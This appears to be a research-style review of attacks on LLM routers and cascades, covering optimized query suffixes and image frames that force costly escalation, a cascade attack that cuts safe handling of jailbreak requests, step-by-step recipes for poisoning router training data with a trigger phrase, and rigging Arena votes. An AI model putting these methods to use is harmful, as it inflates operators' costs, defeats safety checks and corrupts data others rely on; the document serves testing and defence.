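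NotDiamond has a tool that returns the routing decision without sending the query to a model, so Shafran and colleagues could test it without paying for answers. An attacker could do the same. When routing between GPT-4o and Mixtral, NotDiamond sent 82% of the questions to GPT-4o, which left only 13 to upgrade. The triggers moved 15% to 21% of these, or two to three questions, to GPT-4o and 1% to 3% of the others to Mixtral, so GPT-4o's final share was between 82% and 85%.

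The small number of questions left to upgrade only partly explains the result. When Shafran and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the strong model's share was 54%, leaving far more questions to upgrade. The triggers still upgraded only 13% to 16% of the weak-routed questions and downgraded 3% to 6% of the strong-routed ones. That puts the final share between 57% and 60%, so an attacker who wanted to run up a bill would have gained very little. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the attack still works but that NotDiamond is more robust than Unify.

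The researchers couldn't test Martian's router because, as of November 14, 2024, it appeared to ignore the customer's list of models and send every query to the same one. The responses were identical whichever models they listed. They reported the apparent bug to the company.

None of this shows how much of the effect came from the search, because random strings alone had changed which model the open routers chose for many queries.

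### How far an attacker can multiply the bill

Most of the difference in cost between Unify and OpenRouter comes from how often each service normally used its strong model. Let c_s be the average cost of a query that the strong model answers, c_w the average cost of one that the weak model answers, and ε the strong-model share in normal traffic. Without an attack, the average query costs ε·c_s + (1 − ε)·c_w. If an attack moves every query to the strong model, each one costs c_s. The largest possible cost multiple is

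M = c_s / (ε·c_s + (1 − ε)·c_w).

M grows as ε shrinks, but it can't exceed 1/ε however cheap the weak model is. That limit is 2 for ε = 0.5 and 25 for ε = 0.04. How close M gets to the limit depends on the price gap. The OpenRouter totals imply that GPT-4o cost about 12 times as much per question as Llama 3 70B, although the totals are rounded and the true ratio could be from 10 to 16. At a ratio of 12, M is 1.8 for ε = 0.5 and 8.3 for ε = 0.04.

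The table applies the same price ratio to the three services that could be tested. Only the OpenRouter row fits by construction.

| Service | Normal strong-model share | Largest possible multiple | Multiple under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotDiamond (GPT-4o and Mixtral) | 82% | 1.2 | 1.00 to 1.03, calculated from the shares |
| Unify | 49% | 1.9 | 1.7, measured |
| OpenRouter | 4% | 8.3 | 8.3, measured with a working trigger |

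A product that rarely uses its strong model is therefore the most exposed, and it also saves the most by routing. M is the cost of sending everything to the strong model divided by the cost with routing. If a router cuts the bill to a tenth, an attacker can multiply that bill by ten. NotDiamond advertised tenfold savings at the time of the tests, so a buyer could take that figure as an estimate of the worst case.

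M applies only to the attacker's own queries. If one customer sends a fraction a of the traffic and upgrades all of their own queries, the total bill rises by a × (M − 1), provided their questions are as hard as everyone else's. With M = 8.3 and a = 1%, that is about 7%. An attacker who asks only easy questions adds more to the bill per query, because those questions normally cost c_w and the multiple becomes c_s/c_w, or 12 in this example.

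The formula also assumes answers are equally long with and without the trigger. If the trigger makes the strong model write more, or reason longer before it answers, the bill can exceed the limit. A tester should compare the actual charge per query.

### How R2A learns a router from 120 decisions

Shafran and colleagues had to hope that their triggers would carry over to a router they knew nothing about. R2A, the method of Tang and colleagues, first learns to imitate the target from its visible decisions, then optimizes a trigger on the imitation. The result is a single suffix of at most 30 tokens that the attacker adds to the end of every query. The method works as follows:

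1. Send the target 120 queries and record which model answers each. Tang and colleagues used 40 each from MMLU, GSM8K and MT-Bench-101, a set of conversations with several turns. On OpenRouter, this cost $0.98.
2. Run the same queries through five open routers, and learn a linear map that converts their scores for their own models into scores for the target's models.
3. Add a small trainable router that works from the query's embedding, in case the target resembles none of the five.
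4. Add up the six sets of scores using learned weights, and adjust the weights, the map and the small router together until the total reproduces the 120 decisions as closely as possible.
5. Optimize a suffix that maximizes the combined surrogate's probability of choosing any strong model.

The five open routers, which use quite different methods, are RouteLLM's BERT classifier and fine-tuned language model, GraphRouter, RouterDC and P2L. When one of them is the target, Tang and colleagues remove it from the surrogate.

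The suffix search in step 5 uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens, as in Lin and colleagues' gradient attack. Each round tries 64 variants of the suffix and keeps the best. The search begins with one query and adds another each time the suffix succeeds on all the queries so far, which favours a suffix that works on any query.

R2A combines gradients from several routers, but the same token change may alter one router's output a hundred times more than another's. In a plain sum, the router with the largest gradients would determine every replacement. R2A therefore rescales each router's sensitivities to a range from 0 to 1 across the suffix, then applies the learned weights and adds them up. When Tang and colleagues left out the rescaling, the attack stopped working on the matrix factorization router. The strong-model share was 49% instead of 95%, compared with about 50% with no suffix.

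The small trainable router matters too. Without it, the share on RouterDC fell from 83% to 30%, well below the roughly 63% that RouterDC sends to its strong models without an attack. Tang and colleagues build this part from two narrow matrices instead of one wide one so that there are fewer numbers to learn from 120 examples. That reason can't hold for every target, because with the sizes they report, the narrow matrices have fewer numbers only when the target chooses among 17 or more models. For a target with two models, they hold about 6,200 numbers, while the wide matrix would hold 768.

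Against the BERT classifier, increasing the number of observed decisions from 80 to 120 raised the strong-model share under attack from 58% to 87%. For most targets, more than 120 added little. The $0.98 is the price of these observations only. Each round of the search takes about 31.5 seconds on one RTX A6000 graphics card, so the full 3,000 rounds would take about 26 hours, although the search usually stops earlier.

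### Results by router

Tang and colleagues evaluated each suffix on six sets of questions. Three came from the benchmarks used to build the attack. The other three, which were not used to build it, were SimpleQA (short factual questions), Arena-Hard (difficult requests from real users) and RouterArena (a benchmark for routers). The table gives the average share of queries that went to a strong model, and compares R2A with the best rival method on the same router. The last column gives the lowest upgrade rate consistent with the two shares. The true rate was higher if some queries moved from a strong model to a weaker one.

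| Target | No attack | R2A | Best rival | Upgrade rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 56% | 95% | 88% | 89% |
| BERT classifier | 40% | 89% | 77% | 82% |
| RouterDC | 72% | 94% | 91% | 79% |
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 24% | 77% | 64% | 70% |
| GraphRouter | 64% | 87% | 69% | 64% |
| OpenRouter | 27% | 74% | 44% | 64% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 62% | 81% | 80% | 50% |
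| P2L | 67% | 74% | 74% | 21% |

P2L resisted the attack. It uses a language model with 7 billion parameters to read each query and predict a ranking of many models. On SimpleQA, P2L sent only 16% of unmodified questions to a strong model, so an attack had plenty of room to raise the share, but R2A raised it only to 18%. On average, a standard request for step-by-step reasoning did as well as R2A without any optimization, and Shafran and colleagues' trigger lowered the share to 59%. Tang and colleagues describe R2A as substantially better than earlier methods across routers, but it wasn't on P2L or the fine-tuned language model. They don't explain why P2L is harder to influence. It may be because, once they removed P2L from the surrogate, no remaining member worked in a similar way.

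The comparison also put the earlier methods at a disadvantage. Tang and colleagues found those methods' triggers on one router and reused them unchanged on the others, whereas they fitted a new R2A suffix to each target. They also put every trigger after the query, although Shafran and colleagues designed theirs to go before it. The comparison is fair for an attacker who has one ready-made trigger, but it is weak evidence about which search method is better when both can observe the target.

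Sending a high share of queries to the strong model doesn't always mean a high bill. The two "strong" models in RouterDC's pool have 7 and 8 billion parameters, about the same as its weak ones, so moving queries from weak to strong would add almost nothing to an operator's costs. The label also depends on the pool, since Mixtral 8x7B counts as strong in GraphRouter's and weak in RouteLLM's.

The RouteLLM rows also make the attack look stronger than it is, because whichever RouteLLM router was the target, the surrogate included at least one other trained on the same Chatbot Arena votes. The OpenRouter row is the best guide to a closed commercial product.

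### OpenRouter's unstable baseline

The OpenRouter figures average three runs, and the router's decisions on the same kind of query varied widely between runs even without an attack. On GSM8K, the strong models' average share was 37%, with a standard deviation of 53 points. A share can't go below 0% or above 100%, so one run must have sent nearly every problem to a strong model and the other two few or none. On MT-Bench-101, the average share was 32%, with a standard deviation of 46 points.

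This makes part of the result hard to interpret. On these two benchmarks, the strong-model share was between 68% and 91% with every suffix that Tang and colleagues tried, including the request for step-by-step reasoning. Perhaps almost any added text makes the router send such questions to the strong model more often. Or perhaps OpenRouter's behaviour changed between the unmodified runs and the others, in which case the measured effect of R2A includes the effect of that change.

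The other benchmarks are more informative. On RouterArena, the share without an attack was 25% in all three runs, and R2A raised it to 93%. On MMLU, R2A raised it from 12% to 89%. No rival attack exceeded 35% on either benchmark. On SimpleQA, R2A raised the share from 0% to 31%. On Arena-Hard, it rose only from 57% to 61%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. R2A does change OpenRouter's choices, but how much depends heavily on the kind of question.

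Tang and colleagues report that the average cost per million tokens rose 2.7 times on MMLU and 2.9 times on RouterArena. Both increases are below the maximums of 8.3 and 4 times that the formula gives for a free weak model. This is unsurprising because the strong group contained six models from three companies, and the suffix wasn't optimized to reach the most expensive one.

The cost per query matters most to an operator, and it depends on the length of the answers as well as the cost per million tokens. On RouterArena, the average answer grew from 356 tokens to 740. If output tokens make up most of the bill, the cost per query there rose about 6 times, twice the rise in cost per million tokens. On SimpleQA, the average answer shrank by half, from 1,034 tokens to 513, which would offset some of the higher price.

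### The GPT-5 test

Tang and colleagues also claim that R2A works on ChatGPT's Auto mode, where GPT-5's router chooses between a quick answer and the slower, more expensive Thinking model. They treated the routing decisions as hidden and used a suffix optimized for OpenRouter. They asked each of 50 questions, drawn at random from the three new benchmarks, with and without the suffix, using temporary sessions so that a user's history couldn't affect the result.

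The first kind of evidence comes from a language model that judged the two answers to each question. Overall, it preferred the answer to the question with the suffix for 32 questions (64%) and the answer to the plain question for 18 (36%). If the suffix made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in 15. The gap was wider on diversity, one of the judge's criteria, at 72% to 28%, which is unlikely to be chance.

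The other evidence comes from the style of the answers. Tang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words and short phrases in GPT-5's answers to tell Thinking mode from the quick mode, Instant. It gave known Thinking answers an average score of 0.87 and known Instant answers 0.23. Answers from Auto mode scored 0.41 without the suffix and 0.69 with it. If each Auto answer came from one mode or the other and the suffix had no other effect on style, the share going to Thinking rose from about 28% to about 72%.

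That second condition is doubtful because the suffix may change how a model answers even if the router makes the same choice. The suffix that Tang and colleagues print for OpenRouter contains recognizable English words that look like part of an instruction, while most of the others are gibberish. A model that receives such a fragment might well write a longer and more varied answer. The judge's criteria reward such answers because they include comprehensiveness and diversity but not correctness, even though SimpleQA questions have known answers.

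Tang and colleagues checked whether suffixes affect the answers, but on a different model with different suffixes. They ran 30 GSM8K problems on GPT-4 with the suffixes for the matrix factorization router and the BERT classifier, and accuracy didn't fall. It was 87.8% with the first suffix and 81.6% without it, and 89.7% both with and without the second. A single run over 30 problems can't produce these percentages, so they must average several runs or cover a different number of problems. The two scores without a suffix differ by 8 points, though they come from the same model on the same benchmark, so the check is too noisy to detect a modest effect. It also measures only whether maths answers are right, not their style.

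Changes on OpenAI's side could also have produced a difference. Willison, a software developer, reproduces an announcement from GPT-5's launch period in which OpenAI says that the "autoswitcher" had been broken for part of a day and that the company was adjusting the router's decision boundary. Tang and colleagues don't report the order in which they asked the questions. If they asked all the plain questions first, an adjustment before they asked the others would look like a successful attack.

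One detail does support their reading. In the case they describe at length, GPT-5 answered a question about the pressure of carbon dioxide immediately and incorrectly without the suffix, but with the suffix it reasoned for 51 seconds and answered correctly. Thinking time is much better evidence of routing than style, and the interface displayed it, so they could have reported it for all 50 questions. They may also have been able to see which model answered. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, users could at one point see this by hovering over the "Regenerate" button, though that display may have been removed by the time of the test.

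The suffix probably made GPT-5 think more often, but nobody has measured by how much. Running the same 50 questions in Instant mode, with and without the suffix, would settle most of the doubt. The router doesn't choose the model in that mode, so if the judge still preferred the answers to the suffixed questions, the suffix itself would explain the preference.

The stakes are also smaller here than on a service that bills by the token. ChatGPT users who can select Thinking by hand gain little from tricking the router, and OpenAI bears the extra cost. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes a later version with its own automatic switching system, and the GPT-5 result is only weak evidence about that system.

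### Replications, vendors and a changing target

No other group appears to have repeated R2A on OpenRouter or GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues attacked the four RouteLLM routers, and Kassem and colleagues used no triggers on their two commercial ones. The closest thing to a replication comes from Tang and colleagues themselves, who tried Shafran and colleagues' method on OpenRouter more than a year after the original tests. The share of queries sent to a strong model rose from 27% to 44% on average, reaching 91% on GSM8K but falling from 25% to 20% on RouterArena. This fits the earlier finding that such triggers are unreliable on OpenRouter, although the pool of models was almost entirely different by then.

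Neither group describes a vendor's response to the attack. Shafran and colleagues record no contact with a vendor beyond the bug report to Martian, and Tang and colleagues mention none with OpenRouter or OpenAI. Tang and colleagues say they will release their triggers in a controlled way, but their paper prints one for every router they attacked except GPT-5. A tester should assume that anyone can try the printed triggers, and run them first.

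Routing vendors also have less reason to respond than their customers do. OpenRouter says it charges no extra fee for its Auto Router and that the customer pays the standard rate of whichever model the router selects. The loss from an attack falls on the developer who built a product on the service.

That developer may not know which router is making the decisions. According to OpenRouter's *Auto Router* documentation, NotDiamond powers the service. If this was already true in late 2024, NotDiamond's technology sent 82% of questions to the strong model in one set-up and 4% in the other. It would also have resisted the triggers in one set-up, while some of them moved every question in the other. So robustness measured on a vendor's own interface may not carry over to a product that resells the router.

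Elsewhere, OpenRouter describes what seems to be a newer engine. A fast decision model rates each request, and a policy weighs the rating against live prices, benchmark results and whether the provider has already stored part of the prompt. The same query can therefore go to different models on different days without any attack. OpenRouter's *Auto Router* guide explains that later turns in a conversation also depend on earlier ones, and that customers can request a report listing the candidate models, their estimated costs and the reason for the choice. An attacker with an account can read the same report, so a surrogate trained on it could learn more per query than R2A did from the model's name alone.

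A test of a live service has to separate the trigger's effect from these ordinary changes. The simplest way is to send each question twice within a few minutes, once with the trigger and once without, in random order and in a fresh session each time. The tester should log the model, token counts and price of every reply, and repeat the whole test on several days. The tester should also send some questions twice without the trigger, to measure how often the router's choice changes anyway. Only changes beyond that rate count as the trigger's effect.

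## Testing cascades that escalate when the small model is unsure

Unlike a router, which scores the query, a cascade scores the weak model's answer and passes the query to the strong model if the weak model's confidence falls below a threshold. The operator calibrates this threshold on past queries, as with a router. The fraction of queries passed up is the deferral rate, the cascade's equivalent of the strong-model share. To force a query to the strong model, an attacker only has to push the weak model's confidence below the threshold.

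Operators can measure the weak model's confidence by the probability it gave its chosen answer, or by the average probability of all the tokens it wrote. They can also sample several answers and check how far they agree, or ask the model to state its confidence in words. Stated confidence is vulnerable to attack too. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that altered inputs and jailbreak prompts distort it badly.

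An attacker can also raise the small model's confidence so that the cascade accepts a wrong answer. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) calls this an overconfidence attack, and calls lowering the confidence an underconfidence attack.

### A forced escalation pays for both models

Suppose the weak model costs 1 cent per query, the strong model costs 12 cents, and 10% of queries normally go to the strong model.

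| Average cost per query | Router | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 2.1 cents | 2.2 cents |
| Every query forced to the strong model | 12 cents | 13 cents |
| Strong model for everything, with no router or cascade | 12 cents | 12 cents |

An attacked cascade costs more than having no cascade, because the operator also pays for the weak model's discarded answer, whereas an attacked router costs about as much as having no router. Every query in a cascade incurs the weak model's full cost, so the largest possible cost multiple becomes M = (c_w + c_s) / (c_w + ε·c_s), or 5.9 here.

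The extra cent matters more as the two models' prices get closer. If the strong model costs 3 cents, a forced escalation costs 4, a third more than using the strong model directly. Checking confidence can also be expensive. If the operator samples five answers from the weak model, a forced escalation in the first example costs about 17 cents.

Forced escalations can also slow the service for other users. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *GateDrain*, attacked an image classifier that runs on a small device and sends uncertain images to a larger model in the cloud. Small changes to the pixels raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%. The cloud model reaches its capacity when the attacker's share of all requests is

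φ = (μ/Λ − q) / (q′ − q),

where μ is the number of requests per second that the cloud model can serve, Λ is the total number arriving, and q and q′ are the deferral rates of ordinary and manipulated requests. In their set-up, with μ = 36.5, Λ = 50, q = 46% and q′ close to 100%, the attacker would need about half of the traffic. If the cloud model could serve only 25 requests a second, about 7% would be enough. An operator who sizes the strong model tightly around its normal load, which is the point of a cascade, is therefore the easiest to overload.

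### The Forced Deferral Attack

The attack of Liu and colleagues works on cascades that answer questions about images. It leaves the question alone, shrinks the image slightly and puts a patterned frame around it. The frame is 16 pixels wide on an image of 448 by 448 pixels, so it covers about 14% of the area. The attacker makes the frame once and reuses it on every image:

1. Give the weak model a clean image and a question, and record the probabilities it assigns to the possible tokens at each step of its answer.
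2. Flatten these probabilities by dividing the model's raw scores by a temperature T of 3 or 4 before converting them. The order of the candidate tokens stays the same, but the favourite's lead shrinks.
3. Adjust the pixels of the frame until the weak model's probabilities on the framed image match the flattened ones, on average over many training questions.

Keeping the order matters because the strong model will see the same frame, and the attacker wants a good answer from it. When Liu and colleagues instead trained a frame to make all tokens equally likely, the cascade's accuracy on one benchmark was 72.7%, compared with 74.4% without an attack and 89.7% with the flattened version.

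The tests used two pairs of models, Google's Gemma 4 (E2B as the weak model and 26B as the strong one) and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL (2B and 32B), on multiple-choice questions from the benchmarks MMBench, MMMU and ScienceQA. They covered three confidence measures, and the attacker knew neither the measure nor the threshold. On MMMU, the frame lowered the probability of the chosen answer from 0.87 to 0.04 for Gemma and from 0.73 to 0.09 for Qwen. The average token probability fell less, from 0.86 to 0.49 for Gemma and from 0.80 to 0.59 for Qwen. The agreement between sampled answers roughly halved.

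Liu and colleagues plot the deferral rates as curves and describe them as close to 100% under attack for most thresholds, including strict ones that defer only a small fraction of normal queries. Their accuracy figures are consistent with this. With Qwen on MMMU, the attacked cascade scored 59.7% whether the operator set the threshold to defer 10% or 30% of queries, as one would expect if the strong model was already answering every query.

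The answers got better, as the attacker intended. The table shows the cascade's accuracy with a threshold that normally defers 10% of queries.

| Models | MMBench | MMMU | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no attack | 74.4% | 40.2% | 74.8% |
| Gemma, with the frame | 89.7% | 55.1% | 87.3% |
| Qwen, no attack | 80.2% | 42.0% | 88.4% |
| Qwen, with the frame | 88.9% | 59.7% | 94.9% |

The MMBench figures have a standard error of about 3 points because that test had only 117 questions. The other two sets had 910 and 2,017 questions. A frame trained on MMBench worked almost as well on the other two benchmarks.

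Liu and colleagues say that the attacker needs the weak model's raw scores, but they train the frame's pixels by gradient descent, which requires the model's parameters. They suggest that a surrogate from the same family would work, but they report no test of a frame on a weak model other than the one it was trained on. Their tests across model families change only the strong model. An operator whose weak model is open should assume that the attack works, but whether it works on a private weak model is unknown.

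Blurring the images hardly changed the deferral rate, and a written instruction to question the first choice raised it moderately. The reported controls don't include a plain or random frame of the same width, so a tester should add one.

### Suffixes that raise the bill or lock in a wrong answer

Sun, Chen and Li (*When Efficiency Backfires*, 2026) attacked text cascades built like FrugalGPT, in which a separate small model such as BERT or GPT-2 accepts or rejects the answer. They tested 33 combinations of models in two or three stages, on nine datasets. They use "cascade failure" to mean that errors in the early stages determine the whole system's result, so the system loses accuracy, savings or both.

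The attack adds a suffix to the query. The suffix alternates between pieces that make the weak model answer wrongly and pieces that steer the decision module. When searching for a piece that steers the decision module, the attacker prefers candidates that don't correct the weak model's wrong answer. The attack always pushes queries that the weak model still answers correctly up to the strong model, and a setting p fixes the fraction of wrongly answered queries to push up as well. With p = 1 the attack aims for the highest bill, and with p = 0 it tries to keep wrongly answered queries from reaching the strong model.

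The table gives results for a cascade of Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3.5-MoE on SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Cost is measured in tokens, weighted by the size of the model that processed them, rather than in dollars.

| Condition | Deferral rate | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 42% | 84.0% | 102 |
| Random suffix | 77.5% | 68.5% | 215 |
| Attack with p = 1 | 91% | 66.0% | 255 |
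| Attack with p = 0 | 26% | 16.0% | 61 |
| Strong model alone, no attack | none | 86.5% | 277 |

The attack with p = 1 raised the cost by 148.9%, the headline result of Sun and colleagues, and erased 87% of the cascade's savings. A random suffix, chosen without any search, erased 65%. The optimized attack sent at least 84% of the normally accepted queries to the strong model, compared with 61% for the random suffix. A tester could therefore find most of this cascade's weakness in an afternoon, using random suffixes and no optimization.

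The cascade still cost less than the strong model alone because the weak model was so cheap and 9% of queries stopped there. Routing doesn't easily explain the 66% accuracy, since the strong model answered 91% of the queries and normally gets 86.5% right. The suffix must have damaged the strong model's answers too, so a user who wants good answers would gain nothing from this attack.

With p = 0, the cost fell by 40% and accuracy fell from 84% to 16%. An older and weaker cascade, with GPT-2 as the weak model and BERT as the decision module, shows how this happens. On a set of news headlines about gold prices, the suffix reduced the share of queries for which the decision module made the right choice (stopping if the answer was right, escalating if it was wrong) from 86.5% to 18%. The paper's largest fall in accuracy, 84.6%, is a relative change, from 81.0% to 12.5% on a three-stage cascade.

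The p = 0 setting can also be used to bypass safety measures. It cut the share of harmful WildJailbreak requests that the two-stage Qwen and Phi cascade handled safely from 97% to 18%. With p = 1, the share fell only to 86.5%, because most requests then reached a model that refused them.

### Aims and access compared

The Forced Deferral Attack suits a user who wants the strong model's answer at the weak model's price. It requires only the weak model from the cascade, and one frame works for all queries. The white-box attack of Sun and colleagues requires the parameters of both the weak model and the decision module. Their algorithm also takes the correct answer to each query as input, which an attacker who only wants the answer doesn't have. It runs separately for each query, and one search may score over 150,000 candidates, about 50 times the maximum for the universal triggers of Shafran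 and colleagues.

Sun and colleagues also tried suffixes on cascades other than the ones they had optimized them for. These suffixes, which came from the p = 0 setting, lowered accuracy in every case, but their effect on cost varied. Replacing the BERT decision module with DistilBERT made the attacked cascade 36% cheaper than normal, while replacing it with ALBERT, another small classifier, made it 59% more expensive. On cascades built from commercial models, such as Grok 3 mini followed by Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy fell from 91–94% to 70–78%. Sun and colleagues write that the attack also raised the cost in this setting, but in their tables the cost fell by 10% to 45% in every commercial cascade. They have therefore shown that an outsider can make such a cascade less accurate, but not more expensive.

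An outsider who knows only whether each image went to the cloud can carry out one version of Gu and colleagues' attack on image classifiers, which needs at most 31 observations per image. They point out that response time may reveal where an image went, since the cloud model took 27.4 milliseconds and the local one 1.3, although they didn't test this over a real network. Hiding the name of the model that answered therefore protects a cascade less than it protects a router.

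### Defences that the researchers tried

Liu and colleagues tried to counter the frame by compressing the image as a JPEG, adding noise and reducing the number of colours. JPEG compression helped most, but none of the three restored normal deferral. They didn't try cropping the outer pixels, which would remove this frame, though an attacker would probably respond by spreading the pattern over the whole image. In their comparison, a whole-image pattern did nearly as well as the frame when confidence was measured by the answer's probability (86.3% accuracy against 89.7%), but much worse when it was measured by agreement between samples.

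Sun and colleagues tried adding random noise to the numerical representation of the suffix. On the gold headlines with p = 0, this raised accuracy only from 23% to 29%, compared with 78% without an attack. The method also assumes that the operator knows which part of the query is the suffix. They also tried three filters that look for improbable text, odd characters, or words that break into unusually many tokens, and cut words from the end of suspicious queries. These raised accuracy to between 41.5% and 50%.

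Stricter filters caught more attacks but altered more harmless queries. At its strictest, the filter for improbable text stopped about 62% of attacks and altered 25% of harmless queries. The token-count filter stopped about 79% and altered 46%. Either false-alarm rate would be hard to accept in a product meant to save a little money per query.

### What to measure on a cascade

The first measurement compares the deferral rate on the same queries with and without the trigger, using random text or a plain frame as a control. As with a router, both increases and decreases matter, because the p = 0 attack lowers the overall rate.

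The cost per query has to include every call: the weak model's answer, any extra samples, the decision module and the strong model. A log that records only the model whose answer the user saw leaves out the weak model's cost on every escalated query.

Measuring accuracy takes three runs: the cascade on clean queries, the cascade on triggered queries, and the strong model alone on triggered queries. The third run separates the trigger's damage to answers from the effect of a change in routing. In the GPT-2 cascade, for example, the suffix lowered the strong model's own accuracy from 76% to 63%. Accuracy can't replace the cost figures, because an attack on cost may leave the answers unchanged, as Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*.

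The reverse case, a wrong answer that looks confident, needs a separate metric, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the attack on the gold headlines with p = 0, the cascade accepted 79% of the weak model's answers and was right on 23% of all queries, so at least 71% of the accepted answers were wrong. A dashboard would have shown fewer escalations and a bill cut almost in half.

On live traffic, where nobody knows the right answers, a team can send a random sample of accepted queries to the strong model as well. The accuracy that a two-stage cascade loses compared with the strong model alone is

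share of queries accepted × (weak model's error rate − strong model's error rate),

with both error rates measured on the accepted queries. Sun and colleagues use this relation to argue that a cascade is always less accurate than its strongest model, provided that model is at least as good on every group of queries. Their own data contain an exception, since the GPT-2 cascade scored 78% on clean headlines and its strong model 76%. A team should therefore measure the loss instead of assuming it.

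The same sample will catch errors that no attacker caused. Many confidence measures record only how concentrated the model's probabilities are, so a model that is consistently wrong can still appear confident. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding a probe trained to recognize correct answers generally improves the decision about whether to accept an answer. These errors matter most when an accepted answer gets no further review, as in the security systems that *Escalate or Close* (2026) examines, where a fast model can close a case before a slower one sees it.

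None of these tests would find a trigger hidden in the weak model. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) describes a backdoor planted by fine-tuning a model on poisoned data. The backdoor changes the model's uncertainty when the trigger appears, and the model otherwise works normally. So an operator who downloads a fine-tuned weak model has to trust whoever trained it.

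## Checking the data a router learns from

A router can have a hidden trigger too, and an attacker may not need access to the people who train it to plant one. The RouteLLM routers learned partly from public votes comparing two models' answers, and other routers learn from records of past queries. Anyone who can add votes or queries to that data can influence later routing.

Some products train their routers on user feedback on a large scale. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, runs a router called Max, which draws on more than 5 million community votes, according to Arena's *Introducing Max*. The *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that OpenAI trains continuously on users' behaviour, including when they switch models and which responses they prefer. OpenAI has since removed that router for free users and those on the $5 plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows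 why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

### A trigger planted in the training data

Lin and colleagues, whose attacks on finished routers appear above, also poisoned routers during training. Theirs seems to be the only published experiment of this kind. (Kassem and colleagues use the word "backdoor" for their test of where harmful requests go by default, but they planted nothing.) Lin and colleagues combined the Chatbot Arena votes with 30% of the comparisons that GPT-4 had judged, and kept only contests between a strong and a weak model. They then did the following:

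1. Pick the 10% of queries on which the strong model was least likely to win, which are mostly easy ones.
2. Copy these queries and put the same three-word phrase, made of invented words, in front of each copy.
3. Label every copy as a win for the strong model.
4. Add the copies to the data, keep the originals, and train the router as usual.

The original queries keep their "easy" labels, so only the added phrase distinguishes them from the copies labeled "hard". After training, the router should handle ordinary queries as before and send any query containing the phrase to the strong model.

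The table shows how often that happened and how much routing accuracy on ordinary queries fell relative to a clean router. Lin and colleagues also ran the attack on a random 10% of queries.

| Router | Triggered queries sent to the strong model, easy queries poisoned | The same, random queries poisoned | Accuracy lost, easy queries poisoned | Accuracy lost, random queries poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
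| Similarity-weighted ranking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.12% |
| Matrix factorization | 85.9% | 77.5% | 0.20% | 0.72% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 97.9% | 92.2% | 4.79% | 7.23% |

Poisoning easy queries worked only slightly better than poisoning queries at random. The phrase alone changed the accuracy of clean routers by less than one point. Lin and colleagues don't report how many of the test queries the clean routers already sent to the strong model. Even if it was half, the upgrade rates would be about 72% for matrix factorization and 96% for the fine-tuned language model.

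The poisoning was hard to detect from performance on normal queries. If a clean router chose correctly on 800 of 1,000 test queries, the poisoned language model would make about 38 more mistakes, which a careful team might notice. The poisoned matrix factorization router would make fewer than two more, a difference that ordinary retraining could easily cause.

Similarity-weighted ranking resisted the attack, and a 25-token phrase moved only 1.31% of queries. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the design, which has no trainable parameters for the poison to change, but their threshold may also have contributed. Their readable triggers raised the average score of a finished similarity-weighted router by 15 points but left most simple questions with the weak model, while a much smaller rise sent most queries to the strong model at Zhang and colleagues' median threshold. Lin and colleagues'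 threshold was therefore probably far above most scores. If so, poisoning that raised the scores slightly would not have moved any queries.

Promptfoo's *Life-Cycle Router Misrouting*, an entry in a catalogue of vulnerabilities, records no independent reproduction of the attack. It recommends similarity-weighted ranking as a mitigation. This is poor advice for a product open to the public, because triggers added to queries work on that router without any poisoning. The router also uses the votes to route every query, so bad votes can affect it as soon as the operator adds them, without retraining.

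### How much poison the attack needs

Lin and colleagues describe the poisoned share as 10% of the simple queries in one place and 10% of all the data in another. Their data had about 116,000 comparisons before cleaning, so 10% of all the data would be at most 11,600 poisoned comparisons. The attacker would have to cast all of these as public votes, because GPT-4 judged the comparisons that weren't public votes. That is a lot of votes, and Lin and colleagues report no results for a smaller share.

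Work on other kinds of model suggests that less poisoned data might be enough. *SAFER* (2025) studied reward models, which learn to score answers from the same kind of preference data. Flipping 0.5% to 5% of the labels, chosen for their bearing on safety, made these models much worse at judging safety, while their performance on ordinary chat held up. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor in a language model hardly grows with the amount of training data. If the same is true of routers, collecting more votes would not make an attack much harder, but nobody appears to have tested this.

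Lin and colleagues edited a dataset on their own machines. Attacking the live site takes more work. The attacker writes a query containing the phrase, and the site picks two models at random without naming them. The attacker's vote is useful only if one model belongs to the strong group and the other to the weak one, and the attacker can tell which is which.

### Rigging votes on Chatbot Arena

The site hides which model wrote each answer, but this does little to stop an attacker from targeting a model. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, trained simple classifiers on the words in models' answers. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers recognized a target model's answer more than 95% of the time for most of the 22 models tested. An attacker can then vote for or against that model whenever it appears.

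In an offline simulation of this attack using the site's historical votes, moving a model one place near the bottom of the leaderboard took between 126 and 259 votes. Among the top five, six of the eight possible one-place moves took fewer than 1,000 votes, and the other two took 1,236 and 3,125. The attacker also has to submit many queries on which the target model doesn't appear, so pushing the top model down to second place took 557 votes but 35,000 queries.

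Without any defences, the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the classifier. Huang and colleagues write the total cost as

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × (cost of an account) + N × (cost of an action) + (cost of the classifier),

where N is the number of votes or queries, m is the number that the site allows per account, and the brackets mean rounding up. Requiring a login raises the cost of an account, and a rate limit lowers m. A CAPTCHA raises the cost of each action. So does rejecting prompts that someone has already used, because the attacker then needs a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20. At that price, the 35,000 queries above would cost $77,000.

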